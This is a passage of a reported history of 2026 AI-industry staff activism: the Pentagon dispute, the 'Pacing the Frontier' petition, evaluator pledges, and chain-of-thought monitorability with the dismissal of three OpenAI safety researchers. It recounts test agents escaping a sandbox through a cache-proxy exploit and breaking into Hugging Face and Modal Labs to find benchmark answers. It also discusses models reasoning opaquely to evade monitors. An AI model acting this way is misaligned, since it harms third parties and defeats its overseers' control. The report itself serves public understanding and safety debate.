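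Employees rarely go to court on behalf of their employer's competitor, but it isn't clear that the signatories were defying their employers. Altman had publicly criticised the same designation, and Microsoft, OpenAI's major investor, filed its own brief. The signatories were opposing the government, which was a customer of both firms or about to become one. Irpan, who signed, writes that he considered the possible damage to his career and expected little. He thought the Pentagon's decision to leave the contract was fine but the designation was vindictive, a distinction that wasn't needed in the letter. An employee who wanted Google to accept the Pentagon's terms could have signed the brief if it had opposed only the designation, but it also defended the red lines.

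On 12 March, Lin (2026), the judge in the California case, granted a batch of requests to file such briefs. She blocked the government's measures two weeks later, and on 27 August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Her ruling cites a brief from 38 employees in the AI industry, who said the measures discouraged professional debate about the risks of AI. She used the brief to support her finding that the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking out, which the government hadn't disputed. She based the rest of her reasoning on what Trump, Hegseth and Michael had written, so Anthropic would very probably have won without the employees' brief.

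Anthropic then lost its other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The two courts applied different statutes. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", whereas the one in Washington covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. The Pentagon may therefore bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but this ruling doesn't extend to the rest of the federal government.

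Under the second ruling, if staff at other developers persuade their executives to build similar limits into a model, their company can lose its military business even if everyone agrees that its intentions were good. Executives who cite that risk now have a real basis for doing so.

### A statement from organised workers

On the day of the deadline, seven organisations representing workers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft issued what they called their first joint statement, reproduced in Amazon Employees for Climate Justice's *Major worker organizations unite against dangerous AI demands* (2026). They included the Alphabet Workers Union, the Communications Workers of America and a branch for Google DeepMind staff in Britain, where a union drive later followed. They told executives at the three companies to reject the Pentagon's demands, and they wanted Congress to ban the use of AI for violence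 and mass surveillance.

Amazon and Microsoft are relevant because they host government data in their cloud services and have invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI. Their workers might have some influence over a developer that doesn't employ them, because it depends on their employers' money and computing power. The statement extends its demands to the companies those three "invest in", so its drafters evidently had this influence in mind.

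They also asked for much more than the letter's signatories did. They wanted their employers to disclose contracts with immigration and border agencies, and accused those employers of complicity in war crimes. The letter's narrowness probably helped it collect names, since a Google engineer who worried about unreliable weapons but had no objection to border enforcement could sign it and not the statement. But the organisations behind the statement existed before the dispute and could carry on after the deadline passed. On 30 March several of them, with some new partners, published a second statement and called on Congress to stop agencies buying Americans' personal data from brokers without a warrant. Such a law would address the surveillance problem for every developer at once, without anyone having to trust a rival's contract.

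Nicole van Rooijen, who runs the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, did not think Anthropic deserved this support. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) quotes her calling the company's standards "a bare minimum of responsible conduct". She found its existing role in military AI alarming. On her view, the position the employees supported conceded too much from the start.

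### Project Maven and the second Google letter

In 2018 Google's staff won a similar dispute without help from staff at other companies. Thousands of them protested after discovering that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and said in a published set of principles that it would not develop technology designed to cause harm. Defence officials criticised the company harshly, and Bloomberg Government reports that Google's withdrawal set back the Pentagon's development of military AI.

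But Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, as Nolan notes, and the ban that came out of the protest lasted less than seven years. A protest inside one company can change what that company does and still leave the customer free to go to another supplier. "We Will Not Be Divided" tried to address this weakness by getting staff at more than one company to object, though it covered only two of the possible suppliers. xAI had already signed an agreement, and none of its employees joined the letter.

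The two cases differ in too many other ways to show that staff do better against a single employer. The 2018 Maven protest drew thousands of people from one company, while the 2026 letter drew fewer than a thousand from two. Google only had to let an existing contract run out, and the government responded with criticism. In 2026 OpenAI's leaders were deciding on a new contract within hours of seeing the government try to cut a competitor off from much of its business. If Google had faced a threat like that in 2018, its staff might also have lost.

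In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees signed another letter, about classified work. Like the Maven protest, it was confined to one company, and its organisers evidently didn't think the February letter had settled the matter. Google was still doing military work in October, when Sofia Liguori resigned over it.

### Failure, or a higher price

OpenAI's leaders did not stand together with Google's or Anthropic's, so the letter failed at OpenAI on its own terms. A defender could reply that it made the decision harder on OpenAI's leaders. Altman felt he had to promise his staff the same red lines, criticise the government in public and admit that the deal looked bad, and he lost a senior employee. All of this happened, but the letter may not have caused any of it. Anthropic's refusal was a huge news story, and a chief executive who had just taken over a rival's contract had good reason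 to reassure his customers and recruits as well as his staff. The same defence is also easy to make of any failed protest, and it is worth something only if some evidence could count against it.

The drafts of OpenAI's contract would be the most useful evidence of whether the letter worked. If the company asked for stricter limits after the letter appeared, and its internal messages mention the staff as a reason, then the letter had some effect. If the final wording is what the Pentagon had already been offering, it probably had none. A comparison with xAI would help a little. The worker groups believed that xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms without any guardrails, and xAI's staff had put no comparable pressure on the company. Stricter terms at OpenAI would be consistent with the letter having worked, but Altman may have wanted different terms than Musk did even without the letter.

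If the letter made the contract more damaging to OpenAI, signatories should also have left the company at a higher rate than colleagues in similar jobs, and more candidates should have turned down its offers that spring. Kalinowski's departure alone can't establish this, because she was one person and might have resigned over the contract even without the letter.

Google is the better test of whether employees influenced the decision, because it was still negotiating over classified work when the letter came out and its executives had more time to consider it. If they held out for limits they hadn't previously sought, or turned down particular uses, the two letters and the appeal to Dean are plausibly part of the reason. If Google accepted the standard clause on the Pentagon's timetable, there would be little reason to think its employees had made the decision any harder.

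## The "Pacing the Frontier" petition of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, five months after the letter on military use, a larger group of employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for tools to control the speed of AI development. Several of their executives were willing to sign it too. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face a week earlier.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had been testing its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents find and exploit weaknesses in real software. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises OpenAI's account, in which the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in a cache proxy, a server that stores copies of files fetched from elsewhere. They then gained wider permissions until they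 reached a machine with internet access. From there they targeted Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, as a likely place to find the benchmark's solutions.

The agents used stolen credentials and further exploits to get into Hugging Face's production systems, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They also attacked a second company, Modal Labs. The whole episode lasted four days, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*. The damage was small, but Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own days before OpenAI traced it to a test of its own models.

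The break-in probably explains some of the petition's signatures and much of the attention it received, but the signatories never mention it. Metz and Ghaffary note in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Bloomberg had reported staff circulating the text before its launch. A week would have been very little time to draft the petition and collect more than a thousand names at nearly a dozen companies, so work on it probably began earlier. The petition was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. Anthropic had published research on this in June.

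### What the signatories asked for

The statement has two short paragraphs of argument and a one-sentence request. The signatories first say that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, there is "a real risk" that capabilities will grow faster than anyone can understand or control the resulting systems. The world may then need time to deal with the danger. But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together.

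The signatories therefore want the US government to "support an international effort" to develop those tools. Before any slowdown, that effort would have to produce the tools and someone would have to use them. The signatories don't describe the tools or say who would decide to use them, on what evidence, or how far development should slow. They also ask nothing of their own employers. Nolan suggests that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. Some experts compare this to nuclear arms control.

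The petition also doesn't call for an immediate pause, describe how bad the outcome could be, or use the word "extinction". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his newsletter, thezvi, that these omissions let people sign even if they thought a slowdown was premature or had quite different views of the risk. The word "pacing" also helped, because it doesn't commit anyone to a "pause" or a "shutdown".

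The personal comments on the petition's website suggest he is right. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than panic. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

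Because of this breadth, a signature reveals little about what the signatory would do. OpenAI's executives couldn't tell from the list how many of their staff would object to a training run the following month. The careful wording also didn't prevent misreadings. Gold wrote for CNN, in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, but Sawyer, for one, had not demanded that. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

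Opponents of the petition said they wanted AI to advance quickly. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz replies that most signatories want at least as fast a pace as the opponents want. He says the two sides differ mainly in their forecasts, with opponents expecting progress that is fast by historical standards and signatories fearing far faster progress once AI does the research.

### Who organised it and who signed

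Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the petition. Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* describes their role as support. Employees passed the text around inside their companies. An OpenAI employee known online as "roon" said that he had signed with his real name, but the organisers listed him by his pseudonym because they thought it was "cooler".

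Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gives the count on launch day. The petition's own page showed 1,171 names soon afterwards, and the total later reached 1,386. A copy of the launch-day list, saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, breaks the first 1,134 down by employer:

- Anthropic: 533
- OpenAI: 330
- Google: 191
- Meta: 62
- others, including Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon: 18

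Of these, 267, or just under a quarter, were anonymous, compared with about half on the February letter. Signing was presumably less frightening once senior executives had done it. thezvi noticed that xAI's staff were missing, as they had been in February.

These signatories were a small minority of the companies' employees. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, compared the signatures that evening with staff numbers from LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind, or about 4% overall. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI employee who signed, made a rough guess that 8–10% of frontier staff had signed. On the later total of 1,386, her guess would imply a workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000, whereas Trask counted 26,000 at the three companies. She may have meant a narrower group, since many employees of these companies have little to do with building models.

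As with the February letter, the signatories' leverage depends on their jobs. Recruiters and sales staff signed, but they could not delay a training run by refusing to work on it. OpenAI's pretraining systems lead also signed, as did several colleagues who work on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. A refusal by that team would be hard for the company to ignore, but signing the petition was not a threat to refuse.

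### How a public list changes expectations

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". A belief can be widely held without being common knowledge, because people may not know that others share it.

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI and another at Anthropic each privately think that developers need some way to slow down together, but would say so in a meeting only if they expected support. Each hears nothing from the other's company and assumes that people there are content, so both stay silent.

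Now suppose a friend tells her in confidence that hundreds of people at Anthropic agree with her. Her counterpart there doesn't know she has heard this, so he still expects OpenAI's staff to say nothing. He therefore says nothing himself, and she can predict that. If the friend then tells him about OpenAI, also in confidence, she won't know that he has heard. Each private message removes one doubt about what the other person knows but leaves another.

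Because the list of signatures is public, an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee can both see 533 signatures from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, and each knows that the other can see them too. If the Anthropic employee raises the subject at work, she can now expect colleagues to recognise her opinion as respectable. She can also expect them to know that she knows this, so they won't be surprised when she speaks. The OpenAI employee can reason the same way about her, which neither could do based only on a private conversation.

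However, the petition only made it common knowledge that the signers supported developing tools to pace AI. The engineer can't expect anyone to refuse work, because nobody promised to, and a public list of people who had promised would surely be much shorter. She also learns that about nine in ten Anthropic employees hadn't signed by the end of launch day. They may have disagreed, been nervous, or never opened the link. The signatures are harder to interpret at a company whose chief executive has signed, since some employees may have signed to please him.

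### Whose petition it was

The signatories included Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer Mark Chen. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the text. This support suggests that the petition may not have been a case of staff opposing their leaders.

One explanation is that the leaders were using their staff to press the government. Anthropic had said in June that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" dangerous work, and the petition says the world may need "the option to buy time". Altman and Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, had already called for an international watchdog for frontier models. Altman has said that OpenAI helped with the petition's wording. Axios reports that the day after the launch he told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed the need to slow AI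 development with White House officials.

The companies were also unhappy with how the government had restricted new models. Nolan reports that in the two months before the petition, it had acted under few clear rules, forcing Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The petition was useful to executives who wanted a more predictable system, because a thousand employees seemed to be asking for one on their own initiative.

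Google and Meta provide better evidence that staff were ahead of their leaders. Meta declined to comment on the petition and Google gave only a sentence about developing AI safely, yet about 250 of their employees had signed by the end of the first day. OpenAI's endorsement put any slowdown "at some point in the future". In September, Altman said he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and that this had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Staff may have influenced him, but the break-in may have too.

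In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. He says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. His account makes Anthropic look good, and he gives no figures. But if a few lost candidates can influence a competitor, hundreds of its current employees should be able to as well.

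The answer therefore seems to differ by company. Anthropic's staff joined a position that their leadership already held, while staff at Google and Meta went further than their leaders had. OpenAI is harder to classify because its leaders helped write a text that its staff were also circulating. OpenAI employees could now remind their executives that they had signed, but the text contained no promise that employees could hold the company to, and promises of that kind came in September.

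### Amodei's essays

On 4 September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on frontier developers to agree on a pacing framework among themselves immediately, without waiting for the federal government, in a letter hosted by the New York State Assembly (2026). Eight days later Amodei published an essay that links to the petition and echoes it in its title and stated goal.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the petition he had signed in July. Its signatories had wanted the ability to slow down, whereas he wrote that companies must now improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The other was his fear that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but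 more capable, could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet.

He had thought calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now, he argued, an extra year or two would let them learn a great deal. He was explicit that pacing doesn't mean halting training. His plan had three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its systems, much like an employee's.
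2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Parts of this are legally difficult, he noted, and need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they are complying.

Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and Dario Amodei immediately committed the company to it. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" without committing xAI to anything.

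The US government, which the petitioners had addressed, was less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China. The White House did agree an incident hotline with Beijing that month, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline is for use after something has gone wrong and doesn't give anyone a way to slow development.

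Some readers took the essay for marketing. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a share listing, and investors may like to hear that a company's product is dangerously powerful. But marketing alone would have given Anthropic little reason to follow the essay with measures that slow its own work.

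In November Anthropic announced a speed limit. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and the wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The limit directly affects the automated research that worried the petitioners. Two weeks is a modest delay, and a rival that doesn't observe it can use the time to catch up. Amodei wants the law to impose speed limits on everyone, along with risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's effort to lead by example also draws its competitors into racing towards superintelligence.

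### Whether the companies kept their evaluator pledges

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. They report incidents, examine how the company trains its models and check whether it follows its own safety commitments. Rivals would need assurance from these evaluators, or something like them, before slowing down together.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations soon set out what the pledges would have to include in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They said that evaluators should have full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and disclose the terms of their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedding evaluators might achieve little if they lacked access or resources, or if companies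 ignored their findings.

Anthropic has largely kept its promise. METR's employee-like access had begun by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public, but it can't veto METR's findings.

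These terms came after some resistance. Reuters had reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published. The terms also don't apply to SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons risks. It has narrower access and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is much more limited. Its four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord on AI that companies signed in September, and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, but OpenAI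 acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks like contract work.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessment teams and choose which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral critic, but the assessors' announcements support the article's main points. According to Apollo's announcement, OpenAI may withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons.

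OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI and signed the petition in July, says the company is giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may be true of the models, but the assessors clearly don't have the access to people that an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

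The restriction on conversations matters most to OpenAI's own staff. Assessors may ask to talk to people OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, but if an unapproved employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who signed the petition in July and later saw something alarming in a training run therefore couldn't discuss it privately with the team unless OpenAI had already approved her.

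## Shared work on monitorability and the dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Six weeks before OpenAI announced the terms for its assessors, it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They had spent their last months at the company pressing for more cooperation between developers on safety. Korbak and Balesni in particular wanted the whole industry to keep building models whose reasoning people can read, a goal OpenAI's leaders said they shared.

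### Why safety teams want to read a model's reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have built reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers call this writing the chain of thought. A transformer, the standard design for language models, does a limited amount of calculation for each word it produces, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) describes this as a lucky accident. The text is in ordinary language, and models are bad at keeping information out of it even when told to.

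A person or another AI model can therefore check the text for signs that a model is about to misbehave. Investigators can also read it afterwards, as OpenAI's did to find out how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. According to the opening post of *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a forum discussion among safety researchers, developers' main argument that a model is safe to use is that it couldn't carry out sophisticated sabotage without discussing the details in its chain of thought. If the chain of thought stopped being informative, they would need a different argument.

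A developer can lose this advantage through training. If it penalises a model whenever the written reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI says it aims not to put strong training pressure on chains of thought for this reason. Pachocki (2026) says in *An Alien Mind* that the company hid its first reasoning model's chains of thought from users mainly to avoid such pressure.

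Designs such as the looped transformer can have the same result, because they let a model carry more of its reasoning forward as numbers instead of words. Researchers call this "neuralese".

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports that the company can already rely on this kind of monitoring less than before. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and the company has to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. None of these changes requires a new model design, so a ban on neuralese would slow the decline in monitorability but not stop it.

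### Why one company's restraint is worth little

A model that reasons without writing may be cheaper or more capable than one that has to write out its reasoning, so a company that gives up opaque designs could lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Nobody will know how large this disadvantage is until a developer builds a good opaque model and compares it with the best readable ones. If much of the world's AI work moved to the opaque model, the careful company would be monitoring only a small part of what could go wrong.

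This worry became public in September 2026, after The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts feared that OpenAI would make the technique seem normal and that other companies would extend it until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Pachocki called The Information's report "confused", but he too worried about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign its exit agreement, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, since other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

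In questions sent on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had deployed a model that it acknowledged was less monitorable and more likely to try to evade monitoring (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026).

### The 2025 position paper

More than a year earlier, in July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) had argued for preserving readable reasoning, describing it as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Of the paper's 41 authors, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and one at Meta. The three researchers OpenAI later dismissed did not yet work for a developer. Korbak and Wang were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Balesni was at Apollo Research.

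Pachocki and OpenAI's Mark Chen were among the paper's authors, as was Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, so it was hardly an act of defiance. According to The Next Web (2026), the paper asked developers to create standard tests of monitorability, publish the results with each model, and weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release one. Meeting these requests would not prevent a company from building an opaque model.

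The companies accepted much of it in principle. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, recommended making monitorability a key measure in development and deployment decisions (*FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2026). OpenAI promised to publish monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models, but only as long as monitoring remains "an important layer" in its safety strategy. It can therefore drop the promise by changing its strategy, without any rival's agreement.

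European rules offer some help. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market, including five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. As The Next Web points out, regulators would still receive these samples if the reasoning no longer appeared as text. They would see what the model was asked and what it did, but much less of how it got there.

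### What a shared commitment would require

In the summer of 2026, some employees of AI companies were discussing efforts to develop more opaque models. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research and a co-author of the 2025 paper, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid developing such models. Balesni, who had since joined OpenAI, posted a link to it in a company Slack channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from seeing a model's written reasoning. Hindustan Times, which carried a Wall Street Journal investigation of the dismissals, reports that Balesni discussed this proposal with a board member and a senior executive.

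An advantage of such an agreement is that staff could check a planned model against it before the company paid to train it. The opening post of *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* suggests testing the finished model instead. A developer would use a model internally only if, after testers had tried to bring out its full abilities, it still failed at difficult sabotage tasks or a monitor caught it. The developer could use any monitoring tools it had, so an opaque design would be acceptable if better tools made up for the missing text.

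A contributor to the discussion objects that this puts off the argument until the worst time. By then people have worked hard on the model and have strong reasons to ship it, so the company will probably go ahead despite any doubt about the test. The test also covers only misbehaviour that researchers already know to look for. Another contributor thinks it would be easier to get a design dropped once there was clear evidence that it harmed monitoring. The objector answers that this evidence may take several generations of models to appear, and by then the company may be too committed to the design to give it up.

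The objector seems right about the incentives and wants a commitment to cover both design and results. It probably needs to cover both, because models with conventional designs are also becoming harder to monitor.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks for less. Developers could still build opaque models, but they would have to be open about them in three ways:

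- They would report each strong model's opaque serial depth, which is roughly how many steps of calculation it can do in a row before it has to write something readable.
- They would give outside experts their unredacted test results on monitorability, perhaps every six months, and let the experts run tests of their own.
- They would publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability when they choose a design.

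These duties would apply to every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. Rivals would learn something about each other's designs, but Redwood thinks the benefits outweigh this drawback. To reveal less, a company could state a model's depth as a multiple of the depth of a model whose design is already public.

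The reports would need outside verification, and Redwood suggests the verifiers wouldn't have to see the designs. Interviews with employees might be enough if staff also had a way to alert the verifiers to problems. The scheme would then depend on employees being willing to talk frankly to outsiders about their own company's models.

Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address AI safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A joint promise not to build a certain kind of model may raise harder legal questions than the safety work he had in mind. By 1 December OpenAI had proposed that developers show adequate safeguards before they train models past agreed thresholds, with monitorability as the first check. The company left open both the threshold and how a developer would pass,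 according to an AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Balesni's proposal and the forum discussion had tried to specify both.

### METR and the Hugging Face investigation

While Balesni was working on his proposal, Korbak was helping METR investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's leaders had agreed to the investigation, but people inside the company disagreed about its scope. OpenAI says that Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. The company settled on a limited inquiry and named Korbak to the team that worked with METR.

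METR brought in Greenblatt as a contractor to help review the agents' logs. He knew the subject well but wasn't neutral, since he had publicly called for an investigation. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

METR published its report in late August and, in Korbak's words, "revealed the scale of this incident". It also affected people at other companies, including Jacob Coxon, then at Anthropic, who described it as a moment of alarm and resigned within days.

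### The dismissals

Within weeks of The Information's article about Astra, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating a leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* notes that a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms had recently been arrested. The security team called in several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages for their Signal chats with an outside researcher. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

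About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out. The company's first public statement, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, said that three people, whom it didn't name, had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

The three then wrote to OpenAI's board members and its safety committees. They asked the company to keep its September promise to embed outside auditors, and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for backing away from it. They also asked OpenAI to preserve the monitorability of its models, protect open discussion with outside safety researchers, and state clearly how staff may work with those researchers. In a memo on 7 October, a research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. The three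 published their letter the next day.

OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on 9 October, saying the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but they didn't say what the breach was. They also said the company was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Later that month OpenAI described "a pattern of misconduct", again without details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

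### What each side says

The researchers' accounts are more specific than the company's. The table draws on Hindustan Times, The Indian Express and the letter as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

| | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, through channels the company hadn't sanctioned | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are normal security practice | Signal was not an approved channel, but its use was not the only reason |
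| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | His cross-company work was authorised, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material | The same point about Signal |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not a problem |

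Both sides accept that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after an investigation, that Korbak worked with METR on the company's behalf, and that preserving monitorability needs an industry-wide commitment. Neither side has published evidence that would settle their remaining disputes. OpenAI hasn't shown that any of the three leaked a secret, and they deny it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their claim that they were in discussion with board members and top executives while dealing with outsiders. Because the messages were set to disappear, OpenAI may be unable to prove what they contained, and the researchers may be unable to disprove OpenAI's account.

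Wang's case is the least clear. She says OpenAI dismissed her over the email, while the company says it had no problem with her access. OpenAI may object to something she did with that access, but it hasn't said so publicly, and she says she shared nothing.

The researchers haven't proved their explanation either. Balesni says OpenAI dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Korbak believes the reason was that he had spent months warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents. The timing fits their explanation, and so does the lack, by their account, of any written explanation from OpenAI. But the investigation began with a leak about model design, which OpenAI guards closely, and the security team questioned other people too. The three had also criticised the company or its industry in public without losing their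 jobs, which makes it less likely that they were fired for their opinions alone. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and was glad he was allowed to say so.

In later comments on X, Balesni himself was less sure of the motive. He said part of him wished it had just been a badly run investigation, combined with paranoia and lack of sleep. That explanation is plausible, and OpenAI's public statements don't rule it out.

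OpenAI's earlier dismissals can support either side. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that in April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its team for controlling superhuman AI, and Pavel Izmailov, who had moved from that team to reasoning models. Aschenbrenner says he only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He claims that the leak was a pretext and that he had angered the company by taking security concerns to the board, and Mowshowitz finds this credible. But the dismissals could equally show that OpenAI punishes suspected leaks severely, whoever is responsible.

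### Permission that can change afterwards

Korbak and Balesni may have had permission to talk to Greenblatt and still have broken a rule, because an employer can approve the person and the subject without approving the channel or each document. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt. Korbak's assignment to METR presumably covered Greenblatt too, because METR had hired Greenblatt for the investigation. Neither permission made Signal an approved channel. Managers may ignore a missing approval for months while they trust an employee, and can then treat it as misconduct after a leak without changing the written rules.

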